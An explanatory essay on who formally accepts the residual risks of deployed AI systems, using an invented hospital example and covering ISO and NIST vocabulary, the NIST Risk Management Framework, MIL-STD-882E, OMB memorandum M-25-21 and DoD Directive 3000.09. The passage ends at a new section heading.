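# Who Accepted the Residual Risks of a Deployed AI System

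## What it means to accept a residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its safeguards. Every AI system in use carries some. A program that looks for tumours on scans will miss a few, and a chatbot with good filters will still sometimes give harmful advice. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to use the system. Risk acceptance is the decision, by a person or body with the authority to make it, to go ahead despite a stated residual risk. Whoever makes that decision is the risk acceptor.

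People decided whether to accept residual risks from reactors, aircraft and oil wells long before they did so for AI. AI complicates these decisions because several organisations are often involved. One builds the system, another may check it, and another deploys it. Each can decide whether to accept the risk, but each can also assume that another already has. After an accident, it may then be hard to find anyone who decided that the harm was worth risking, and the people harmed may never have known there was a decision to make.

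### Hazards, safeguards and the parties

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a vocabulary of risk management, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged. ISO defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm", such as an AI that can overlook a tumour. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which in safety work mostly means how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A safeguard, which ISO calls a "risk control", is any measure that changes the risk or keeps it the same, such as a filter on a chatbot or a doctor's check of the AI's reading. ISO warns that these measures do not always work as intended or assumed.

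The same vocabulary defines acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". That is hard to reconcile with ISO's note that residual risk can include risk nobody has identified. A hospital board can make an informed decision to accept forty missed cancers a year if someone has estimated that number, but not to accept a kind of failure nobody has thought of. The most it can do about unidentified risks is to proceed knowing that its list of hazards is probably incomplete, and keep looking for more. That is a good reason for ISO's rule that accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review.

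The ISO vocabulary is limited because ISO wrote it for "risks faced by organizations". A missed cancer threatens the patient's life as well as the hospital's reputation and budget, and a hospital can manage its own risks very well while doing little about the patient's.

A risk bearer is anyone who would suffer the harm if it happened, whether or not they use the system, such as the patient or a pedestrian whom a driverless car fails to detect. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or system, known as the "provider" in the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. The operator, or "deployer" in the Act, is the organisation that puts the system to use. A company that runs its own chatbot is both developer and operator. A certifier is an outside body or official that assesses a system or authorises its use.

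Whether a certifier also accepts the risk depends on what it does. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Risk acceptance*, guidance from the University of York on robots and autonomous systems, states that bodies which approve a system's operation have to accept the risk that remains after mitigation. Some regulators have a clear criterion for this, such as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Where there is none, the justification may have to be more ad hoc. A laboratory that only checks a product against a list of test requirements has not accepted the risk, even if the operator later treats its certificate as acceptance.

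### Accepted, tolerated, insured, acceptable

An organisation must know about a risk to accept it. The US standards agency NIST describes any response to a risk, including acceptance, as an "intentional and informed decision" about an identified risk. An instructor in a course from FedVTE, an online training service of the US government, says that acceptance is not "just letting the risk happen", and that whoever accepts a risk should document the decision and base it on all the information available. An organisation that has never noticed or measured a risk tolerates it unknowingly. This looks the same as acceptance from outside, because the system runs and people come to harm at the same rate in both cases. An observer needs a record or an honest witness to tell which of the two took place.

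An operator can transfer the cost of a harm by contract or by insurance. The FedVTE course lists transfer, which shifts the burden of loss to another party, as a separate response to risk. Insurance does not change how many tumours an AI misses, and an insurer that agrees to pay for a harm has not decided that the system should run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people frequently conflate responsibility with liability. When people ask only who must pay compensation, they tend to overlook who made the decision.

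The ethical question remains whether anyone ought to run the risk at all. Article 9(5) of the AI Act obliges the provider of a high-risk system to ensure that its residual risk is judged acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not fully determine the principles for that judgment, and NIST's framework for managing AI risk deliberately leaves the tolerable level to organisations, communities and regulators. The paper is about robots that keep learning after release, but it borrows a distinction from the ethicist Behnam Taebi, between a risk being accepted and being ethically acceptable, that applies much more widely. A company, a market or even a majority may accept a technology because the people affected lack information or have no realistic alternative, so acceptance does not show that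 the risk is ethically acceptable.

Van Lier and colleagues propose that a residual risk is acceptable when it is limited, justified and open to reassessment. Whether it is limited depends on its likelihood and severity, the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small risks add up. Whether it is justified depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress. To illustrate reassessment, they describe a playground whose equipment becomes hot enough to burn children as summers get warmer. The builders' judgment needs to be reassessed even if it was sound when they made it.

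These criteria are fairly loose, and two careful people could apply them to the same system and disagree. They do at least show that whether someone accepted a risk is a separate question from whether the risk is acceptable. An official with full authority and all the figures can accept a risk that is plainly unfair to those who bear it, while a defensible risk may never have been accepted because nobody examined it.

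### What a record has to show

In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor owes the forum an explanation, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose sanctions. The forum can be a court, a regulator, a journalist or a patients' association. Cooper and colleagues find four questions in this account: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances.

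Forums usually ask those questions after harm has occurred. The risk is accepted earlier, so the record of the acceptance must already contain the information needed to answer them. An outsider tracing an acceptance needs to know who decided, by what authority, what they knew, what conditions they set, whom the decision exposed to the risk, and whom the organisation told.

The record should identify who accepted the risk more precisely than "the hospital decided", since hospitals decide things through boards, managers and memos. The acceptor also needs authority, because a signature from someone who had no power to refuse means little. ISO's "risk owner" must have both accountability and authority, and US federal agencies have NIST's *authorizing official*, a senior official who formally assumes responsibility for operating an information system at an acceptable level of risk. The record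 should also state the residual risk as the acceptor understood it, with the figures and how they were produced, because a statement like "The board was aware of the limitations of the technology" could cover one missed cancer a year or a thousand.

A condition of acceptance is a fact about use or safeguards that must hold for the acceptance to remain valid, such as a doctor checking every scan or a car driving only in daylight. If the condition fails, the acceptance lapses. People tend to overlook this because the signed form is still in the file and looks the same.

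ISO's definition of acceptance does not require the acceptor to tell anyone, so a board can knowingly accept a risk on behalf of thousands of patients without disclosing it. NIST's AI framework does call on organisations to document and communicate residual risks, which fall on end users and affected communities as well as the organisation. But telling people about a risk is not the same as obtaining their consent, and Cooper and colleagues add that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for accountability. A patient who has read the figures gains little without a forum in which to raise them.

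### An invented hospital

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI reads 100,000 scans a year. Cancer is present on 2,000 of them (2%), and the AI misses 100 of those (5%). A radiologist also reads every scan and catches 60 of the 100 missed cancers, leaving 40 undetected.

The developer of an AI system that reads scans for cancer has tested it and knows that it misses one cancer in twenty. The developer sells it with the instruction that a radiologist must also read each scan, and the certifier approves it on those terms. The hospital's medical board sees the estimate of 40 missed cancers a year, compares it with how many its radiologists missed on their own, and signs off. An outsider could trace each decision up to this point. The developer accepted a miss rate, because it didn't know how many patients this hospital would scan, while the board accepted 40 missed cancers a year on condition that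 the second reading continued.

Two years later the radiology department is short of staff. If the AI raises no false alarms, the radiologists are reading 98,100 scans it has already cleared and finding 60 cancers, or one cancer in every 1,635 scans. This feels like wasted effort, so the department's manager moves them to other work. The hospital now misses 100 cancers a year.

Neither the developer nor the certifier accepted the extra 60 missed cancers, because their acceptance depended on the second reading. The board accepted only 40. The manager made a staffing decision, which was also a risk acceptance if the manager knew the figure of 60 and had the authority to act on it. If the manager didn't know the figure, the hospital is tolerating the 60 missed cancers unknowingly. If the manager knew it but lacked the authority, the manager went ahead with a risk that was for the board to accept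 or refuse. If the hospital's lawyers respond by buying more insurance, that addresses the financial cost of the 60 but doesn't change whether anyone has accepted the risk.

The change may even have been right. If the radiologists catch more than 60 serious conditions a year in their new work, the extra risk might be ethically acceptable, even if the manager lacked the figure or the authority and so nobody had accepted it.

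The risk rose because of a staffing rota. The AI still misses 5% of cancers, as it did before, so the developer's documentation remains accurate, and an auditor who examined only the model would find nothing new.

The residual risk could also have risen without anyone deciding to change anything. Suppose the hospital keeps the second reading, but the radiologists come to trust the AI, hurry through the scans it has cleared, and catch 20 of its misses instead of the 60 they used to catch.

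| Arrangement | AI misses | Second reading catches | Cancers missed in the end | Who accepted the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful second reading | 100 | 60 | 40 | The medical board |
| Hurried second reading | 100 | 20 | 80 | The board for 40, nobody for the other 40 |
| No second reading | 100 | 0 | 100 | The board for 40; the other 60 depend on the manager's knowledge and authority |

The hurried reading is arguably the hardest case to trace, because there is no memo and the condition still holds on paper. The only way to find the other 40 is to keep measuring what the second reading catches.

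### Many hands

Nobody in the invented hospital behaved monstrously, yet 60 more people a year have an undetected cancer. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the general difficulty "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a decision that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. She counted many hands as one of four barriers to accountability, along with blaming the computer, the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them, and treating bugs as unavoidable. The last barrier bears directly on residual risk, because a developer who excuses errors by saying that all software has them treats the decision to release a product with this many errors as if it were outside anyone's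 control.

In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson still holds individuals responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He then goes through the usual excuses, each of which has an obvious counterpart in the hospital.

The manager is responsible even if any other manager would have done the same. Otherwise, nobody would be responsible for anything that several people were willing to do. On Thompson's account, ignorance would excuse the board only if it were neither deliberate nor negligent. He holds executives responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if they did not foresee the particular act. A board that makes its approval depend on an expensive safeguard should expect that someone will eventually want to save the money.

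"I had no choice" usually means that the speaker did not choose the range of options. Thompson compares officials who say this to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still decides, and a fair judgment of him has to say which alternatives he had. The manager could not get more radiologists, but could have kept the second reading for the patients at highest risk or gone back to the board with the new figure.

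Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. No single person caused 60 missed cancers, but one person did end the second reading without a review and can answer for that. Narrower descriptions let an inquiry assign much of the responsibility, but not all of it, as Thompson admits. After a large disaster, the individual faults, even added together, tend to seem small compared with the harm.

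### The nearest human

When responsibility is hard to place, it may fall on whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern the "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019), after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, a human with limited control over a complex automated system takes the blame, and the technology keeps its reputation.

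One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error. A clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Their choice did not make the headlines, though it looks much like a decision to run a known risk.

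In a similar case, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. American coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft.

Elish also points out that, under the certification standard, an autopilot functions correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Research on human factors shows that people handle such sudden handovers badly. But the certifier assessed only the software, so the risk that a startled pilot would fail to take over was never examined. When the handover fails, the software has still met its standard, which leaves the pilot as the only component that can have malfunctioned.

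Her evidence, a few well-known accidents and their press coverage, shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. She is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She acknowledges that the operators at Three Mile Island did make mistakes, and she gives a counterexample. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to the software and its manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong, and the story reached the public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already been working for months. Crumple zones seem to form most readily when an accident is sudden and public and a human was visibly at the controls.

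In the invented hospital, that human is the radiologist who does the second reading. Each of the 40 cancers missed under the original arrangement has a radiologist's name on the report, and a grieving family will find that name long before the minutes of the medical board. The minutes are the radiologist's best defence, since they show that the hospital expected about 40 misses a year from careful people doing the job properly. According to an essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, such workers also prevent most failures by quietly correcting errors, and the AI then gets the credit. The hospital's managers credit the AI with the service's 98% detection rate, although the AI alone finds 95% of cancers, so the radiologists look superfluous to them.

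### Naming someone in advance

Thompson argues that the problem of many hands is partly of organisations' own making, and that they can decide beforehand who will answer for what. He proposes that after a failure, an organisation should separate individual errors from defects in its structure, then assign particular people to monitor the structure and change it, or recommend changes, when necessary. If they neglect this duty, it will be clear whom to blame for the next disaster, however many people contributed to it. Thompson recognises the irony of addressing the problem by involving more people.

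Oversight works only if the overseers are both independent and knowledgeable. Before the financial crisis of 2007, analysts inside the rating agencies, which assessed the risk of securities, realised that some of the well-rated ones were worth almost nothing. But the agencies weren't independent enough to act on that knowledge. The investment banks pressed hard for good ratings, and this business brought Moody's nearly half its revenue in the year before the collapse. The same worry applies to any certifier that depends on fees from the developers it certifies. It is also hard for overseers to have both qualities, because people learn how an organisation really works by spending years inside it and making friends there, which makes them less independent.

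Accepting a residual risk also requires authority. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended a single director for US intelligence. The director got personal responsibility but never got the power over budgets and staff that the job required. When a BP oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing eleven workers, the crew did not know who was in charge. Several agencies oversaw the drilling, but none had overall authority. The main regulator also had to promote the industry, and the government later split it into three parts to separate these conflicting duties.

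In the invented hospital, the reply would succeed if one named officer answered for the whole scanning service, received regular counts of what the second reading caught, and could stop the service or refuse a change to it. The manager would then have had to ask before moving the radiologists, and someone would have had to write down the number 100 and either sign beneath it or decline to. An officer who reported to the manager, or who saw only the AI's unchanging 5%, would add little more than a name to the file, and would be the obvious person to blame when the missed cancers came to light.

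Such an officer also has no authority beyond the hospital. Suppose the developer releases an update that misses 7% of cancers instead of 5%. The AI now misses 140 a year. If the second reading still catches three in five of them, 56 go undetected, but the board accepted only 40. Nobody at the hospital has changed anything, and its officer will find out promptly only if the developer has a duty to tell her.

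## Rules that require a named official to accept the risk

US federal agencies may not run a computer system until an official has accepted the risk, a role that the hypothetical hospital lacked. The Pentagon has a second set of officials who sign for the risks of equipment that could injure people. These rules require a particular person's signature, whereas the EU AI Act places its duties mainly on organisations. The American rules are older than today's AI systems but now apply to them.

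### The package and the decision

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires agencies to follow NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), usually called the RMF. An agency first categorises a system by how much damage a security failure could do. It then selects and installs safeguards and has assessors check them. After that, the authorising official decides whether the system may run.

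Suppose a benefits agency wants a chatbot to answer questions about disability claims. The manager responsible for it, the "system owner", puts together an authorisation package containing a plan that describes the safeguards, the assessors' report on how well the safeguards work, and a "plan of action and milestones", which lists the known faults and what the agency intends to do about them. Say the assessors find that the chatbot keeps transcripts longer than it should, and that a cleverly worded question can make it reveal part of another claimant's file. The owner might promise to fix the leak within a month and give a reason for leaving the storage period unchanged.

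Under NIST's rules, if the owner repairs a fault, the assessors add the new result to their report and keep the original finding. If the official accepts the fault, it stays in the report and the agency monitors the risk for changes. An investigator can therefore see what information the official had when she signed.

The official reads the package and consults whoever manages risk for the whole agency. She weighs the faults against the agency's tolerance for risk and its need for the chatbot, and decides which faults the owner must fix first. If she approves the system, she sets out in writing the conditions for running it and either an expiry date or a schedule of reviews. She might limit the number of users or switch off the chatbot's access to claim files until the owner has fixed the leak. If she refuses, the system cannot run, and the agency must stop it if it is already running.

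The authorising official can delegate nearly all of this work to a designated representative. According to NIST's (2021) answers to common questions about authorisation, she must do only two things herself: approve the package and accept the risk. NIST also bars the system owner from being the authorising official, since an owner would have a conflict of interest in approving her own system. The head of the agency may have delegated the role to the authorising official, but she cannot delegate those two decisions any further.

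The main limitation for AI is that the RMF deals only with security and privacy risks. The authorising official's decision clearly covers the risk that a chatbot leaks a claimant's file. But if the chatbot wrongly tells a man that he doesn't qualify, and he never applies, nobody has breached security or misused his data, and the authorisation package need not mention how often this happens. An AI system can therefore have a valid authorisation even though nobody has accepted its error rate.

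### Conditions, expiry and a change of official

An acceptance that depends on a condition should lapse when the condition fails, but under the RMF this isn't automatic. The official has to keep checking that the owner is following the conditions, and she may rescind the authorisation if the owner violates one. Until she does, the system remains formally authorised, so somebody has to notice the violation and tell her.

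An expiry date at least forces the official to decide again eventually, and she can do so sooner if she becomes worried. Agencies may drop the date if they monitor a system well enough to keep her supplied with current information. Under this arrangement, which NIST calls "ongoing authorization", she reviews the system at set intervals and remains responsible for "explicitly understanding and accepting the risk" each time. The agency decides how formal her acknowledgement has to be.

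Certain events can also reopen the decision between reviews. One of NIST's examples is a change of authorising official. The new official reads the current decision and the evidence for it. If she finds the risk acceptable, she signs a new or updated decision and takes over responsibility. If she doesn't, she can start a new authorisation, or she can impose new conditions without extending the old expiry date. The rule is sensible because otherwise the only person who ever accepted the risk might have left the agency years ago.

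A significant change to the system can also reopen the decision. NIST's examples include installing a new or upgraded application, but a change counts as significant only if it is likely to affect security or privacy. Suppose the invented hospital belonged to a federal agency, and the developer's update raised the share of missed cancers from 5% to 7%. If the new version protected patients' data as well as the old one, nobody would have a reason under the RMF to reopen the authorisation.

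### Reusing another agency's authorisation

Many agencies use the same software, and repeating the whole assessment each time would be slow and expensive. NIST therefore lets one agency rely on another's authorisation package. The agency that already runs the system must hold a valid authorisation to operate. An official at the second agency then reviews the package and issues an "authorization to use".

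Suppose a housing agency wants to use the benefits agency's chatbot. The benefits official has accepted the risk of operating it. The housing official accepts the risk of using it with her own agency's information, and NIST gives her the same level of responsibility as the benefits official. She has to consider how old the test results are, whether her agency will use the chatbot in a different setting, and how sensitive its data is. If the authorisation package doesn't satisfy her, she can ask for more information or more safeguards. If the benefits agency refuses to add safeguards, her agency can add its own.

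The same division applies when an agency installs identical copies of a system at many sites. The official responsible for developing the system authorises the common version, and each site's official accepts the risk of deploying it there.

An authorisation to use needs no expiry date. It lasts as long as the borrower accepts the risk and the original authorisation meets the requirements. The borrower must make sure that the other agency shares its monitoring results and gives notice of significant changes, which again means those that affect security and privacy. The hospital's officer needed her developer to have a similar duty, although under the RMF the borrower has to arrange it, for example through a contract.

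Reusing another agency's authorisation package saves money because the second official doesn't repeat the tests. Not having to repeat them may also tempt a hurried official to rely on the first agency's signature instead of deciding for herself whether to accept the risk. NIST's text doesn't permit this, but nobody can tell from a signed authorisation to use whether she read the package.

### Sorting hazards by severity and probability

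The Pentagon uses a different method for physical harm. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), better known as MIL-STD-882E, covers hardware and software hazards throughout a system's life. Engineers assign each hazard a severity and a probability, which together determine its risk level. The bands in the first column come from an example in the standard's appendix and give the chance of a mishap over the life of one item, such as one vehicle.

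| Probability over one item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

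A catastrophic mishap can kill someone or disable them totally and permanently. A critical one can cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. A marginal one makes someone miss at least a day of work, and a negligible one causes no missed workdays. The standard also sets thresholds for financial and environmental damage. A sixth probability level, "eliminated", is for hazards that can no longer occur at all, and training and warnings cannot move a hazard into it.

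Under Pentagon policy, the level of a risk determines which official must accept it. The component acquisition executive, the senior buying official of a military service or defence agency, accepts high risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accepts serious risks, and the programme manager accepts medium and low ones. The RMF separates the roles of system owner and authorising official, but Pentagon policy lets the manager who has to deliver the equipment on time also accept some of its risks.

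Suppose the army is buying 1,000 driverless supply trucks, and the camera software may fail to recognise a soldier kneeling by the road. Engineers put the chance that any one truck will kill someone this way during its service life at 1 in 500. The hazard's severity is therefore catastrophic and its probability occasional, which makes the risk high, so the acquisition executive must decide whether to accept it. If she does, she accepts about two expected deaths across the fleet.

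The programme then fits a separate laser scanner that brakes for any obstacle, which lowers the estimate to 1 in 5,000 and the expected number of deaths to 0.2. The hazard is now rated remote and the risk serious, so a program executive officer can accept the risk.

The remote band is very wide. At 1 in 1,100 the fleet would cause 0.9 deaths on average, more than four times as many as at 1 in 5,000, yet the same officer would sign. At 1 in 900 the average would be only slightly higher, at 1.1, but the decision would go up to the acquisition executive. A programme manager who wants to avoid involving the executive therefore has a reason to argue for a lower estimate.

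It would also be hard to prove her wrong. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a death is below 1 in 5,000, the army would need about 15,000 truck lifetimes without one, which is fifteen times what the whole fleet would provide. In practice the figure would have to come from simulations, near misses and engineers' judgement. Numbers are preferable under the standard where good data exist. Otherwise it uses verbal descriptions, in which "remote" means roughly that a mishap is unlikely but possible.

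### Acceptance before exposure

Under Pentagon policy, the right official must accept a known risk before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to it, in trials as well as in regular service. If soldiers will walk beside the trucks in a test, the right official must accept the risk of that test before it starts, even if the army never buys the trucks. One system may therefore need several acceptances over its life.

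The acceptance can also go out of date. AcqNotes' *element 7 accept risk and document*, a page on a defence procurement reference site, quotes the standard's rule on this. If accident reports or users' experience show that a risk is higher or lower than people thought, the responsible official must accept the revised risk. Under a rule like this, the invented hospital would have needed a new signature when hurried radiologists let the number of missed cancers rise from 40 to 80, though someone would have had to count them first. The rule applies only to known hazards, so a programme that doesn't look for new hazards will not need new signatures.

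The standard includes optional tasks. According to Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › System Safety*, a contract that calls for the standard without naming any task makes only Sections 3 and 4 mandatory. Those sections contain the matrix and the acceptance rule, so both apply even when a contract names no tasks.

### Software that acts on its own

The truck's 1 in 5,000 combined the reliability of the scanner, for which the engineers may have good data, with that of the camera software, for which they probably don't. Engineers can measure how fast a scanner wears out, but software fails when it meets a situation it handles badly, and past performance is a poor guide to how often that will happen. MIL-STD-882E therefore assesses software without using a probability. It gives each function a criticality index based on how much control the software has and how bad a failure could be, with 1 the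 most demanding.

| Control category | What the software does | Example on the truck | Index if a failure could kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hardware with no chance for anything else to intervene safely | Steers and brakes alone | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene | Steers, with a separate scanner that can stop the truck | 1 |
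| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete | Requests a turn that a supervisor must confirm | 2 |
| Influential | Supplies safety information, but nobody has to act on it to prevent a mishap | Suggests a safer route | 3 |
| No safety impact | Has no control over anything dangerous | Records fuel use | 5 |

The independent scanner would lower the index from 1 to 2 if the worst outcome were a critical injury, but it doesn't lower the index if the truck could kill someone. The semi-autonomous category also includes software that displays a warning an operator must act on immediately. The engineers' assessment must therefore account for a startled operator, which the autopilot standard that Elish criticised did not require.

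The index determines how much work the programme has to do. At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At index 2, they can skip the code analysis. If the programme doesn't specify or complete the work for index 1, the software's contribution counts as a high risk. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for someone to accept a high risk.

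This creates a difficulty for AI based on neural networks. Engineers can read the code that runs such a network, but its behaviour depends mostly on millions or billions of numbers set in training, and reading those tells them little about when it will overlook a kneeling soldier. If analysing the code means understanding why the software behaves as it does, a programme may never finish. Under the standard, it would then have to call the risk high and take it to the acquisition executive. A programme that interpreted the requirement more narrowly could analyse the conventional code around the network, declare the work complete and avoid taking the risk to the executive.

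### The user's concurrence

For serious and high risks, a "user representative" must formally concur before the official accepts the risk. When a system enters service, the representative is the command or agency that the Pentagon has designated to speak for the system's users. For a test, it is the command or agency responsible for the people and equipment exposed. The representative must be at a level equivalent to the official's, so the army can't pair a program executive officer with a captain, who would find it hard to object.

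The rule fairly clearly exists because the official who accepts the risk works on the buying side, where delay and extra cost are immediate problems, while the soldiers beside the trucks would suffer the harm. Concurrence gives the soldiers' side a chance to object before anyone is exposed, which the patients at the invented hospital did not have.

Even so, an organisation gives this consent, and a private who walks beside a truck need not know that her command concurred or that the estimate was 1 in 5,000. The programme manager can accept medium risks without any concurrence, and some of these are not small. For example, a hazard with a 1 in 2,000 chance of permanently injuring someone over a truck's life is critical in severity and remote in probability, which makes it a medium risk. Across the fleet, that means 0.5 expected injuries and about a 39% chance of at least one.

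The representative speaks only for users, so nobody concurs on behalf of a civilian cycling past the convoy. The engineers should still count her possible death when they estimate the risk, because a mishap can harm anyone.

Concurrence also doesn't cover the risks that commanders take in operations. Suppose the officials accepted the trucks for use in daylight at up to 30 kilometres an hour. A commander under attack might send them through fog at twice that speed because the soldiers at the other end are running out of ammunition. That may well be the right decision, but she is the one who accepted the risk. The earlier signatures were on a form about ordinary service, so they aren't evidence that anyone else accepted it.

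### Waivers for civilian AI

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers part of what a security authorisation leaves out. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It excludes national security systems. The benefits chatbot would probably qualify if staff relied on its answers to decide claims. An agency must test a high-impact system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who oversee it, and offer those affected a way to appeal. OMB gave agencies a year to comply and told them to stop using any high-impact system that didn't comply.

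An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must first assess the system in its context, then explain in writing why compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also track the waivers and report them to OMB. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, as far as the law and government policy allow.

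Publishing a summary of the waiver gives outsiders information that the RMF doesn't, since an authorisation package goes to officials inside government. But a waiver records a decision to do without a safeguard, which is not quite the same as accepting a stated risk. A claimant could learn from the summary that the agency had waived the right to appeal without learning how many wrong refusals it expected. An agency that decides its system isn't high-impact also has no requirements to waive.

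### Autonomous weapons

Under the January 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

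Weapons exempt from this review include systems that engage only targets a human has selected, and human-supervised defences that protect a base or ship from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

A weapon's classification therefore decides whether anyone at this level has to approve it, and people disagree about the classification. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. If a programme describes its drone as selecting only from human-approved targets, the drone may avoid the senior review. Whether that description is fair could depend on how closely the human looked at the targets.

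The Pentagon is also reorganising the offices that deal with these weapons. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to the department's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). He later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and in December *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on a memo about setting it up. A new office doesn't by itself change who must approve a weapon under the directive, but it may change who prepares the case for approval and how hard they push for it.

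### The Pentagon's replacement for the RMF

In September 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2025), announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct with five phases, from design to operations. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the construct would replace the RMF. That might suggest that the role of authorising official would end, at least in the military.

The details, however, suggest that authorisation remains part of the process. The DOD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a chart from the department's chief information officer, shows the RMF's seven steps, still including "Authorize", beside the five new phases. Executive Gov, a news site about the federal government, lists ten principles of the new approach. One is continuous monitoring and authorisation to operate, and another is "reciprocity", which means reusing other organisations'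 assessments. In early September 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Instructions*, still included the Pentagon's 2022 instruction on the RMF.

A newer instruction explicitly extends the requirement to AI. The chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed it on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). It allows the department's components to use only AI applications and services that have received formal cybersecurity authorisation (Vance, 2026, *DOW CIO Issues Instruction to Accelerate Mission Software*). So the Pentagon has changed how it gathers and updates the evidence, but an official still has to authorise the system. Because the authorisation is for cybersecurity, that official may not have to consider how often the AI is wrong.

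### When the signature becomes a formality

An official can sign without reading, and a process that produces piles of outdated documents makes careless signing more likely. The Pentagon gave critics some support when it announced the new construct, complaining that the RMF was "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes". Fed Gov Today's *Federal Cybersecurity Must Move Beyond Managing Security by PDF* reports that an official at the government's civilian cybersecurity agency also wants agencies to stop managing security through static documents. Neither complaint shows that officials sign without reading. The Pentagon was promoting a replacement, and it objected that the old process was slow and left systems vulnerable.

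Workload also affects how closely an official can examine each system. If she is responsible for 150 systems and each authorisation lasts three years, she has to make about one decision a week, which leaves time to read the assessors' main findings and telephone the system owner. If the agency switches to ongoing authorisation with monthly reviews, she has to review about seven systems every working day. Her information will be much more current, but she may do little more than glance at a screen and click. Because agencies choose how formally she acknowledges the risk, that click may be the only record of her decision.

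The usual reply is that a named signatory can at least be questioned. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), a web page updated in September 2025, gives accountability as the purpose of the authorisation step. If the benefits chatbot leaks a claimant's file, an inspector can ask the official why she signed when the assessors had reported that fault. She can't say that the decision belonged to her representative or that the report never mentioned the fault. Thompson's argument about ignorance also applies to her, because her job was to read the package and she should have known what was in it.

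This reply seems right up to a point, but it works best when the harm matches a risk described in the package. It would help the man whom the chatbot wrongly discouraged from applying much less, because the official could truthfully say that nobody had asked her to accept that risk. She could also become another of Elish's crumple zones if her superiors give her 150 systems and no realistic way to refuse one, then point to her signature when something goes wrong. An inspector should therefore ask how many systems she has refused and what happened when she did.

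The questioning also depends on someone knowing that an official signed. The RMF requires agencies to make the decision available to system owners, information officers, and security and privacy officials, a list that does not include the claimant whose file leaked.

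## Rules and contracts that divide risk among developer, certifier and operator

The EU AI Act divides the American authorising official's work among organisations instead of giving it to one person. The developer judges whether the residual risk of a high-risk system is acceptable, an outside body sometimes checks the developer's work, and the operator supervises the system in use. Contracts and insurance policies determine who pays if someone is hurt.

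### Which systems, and from when

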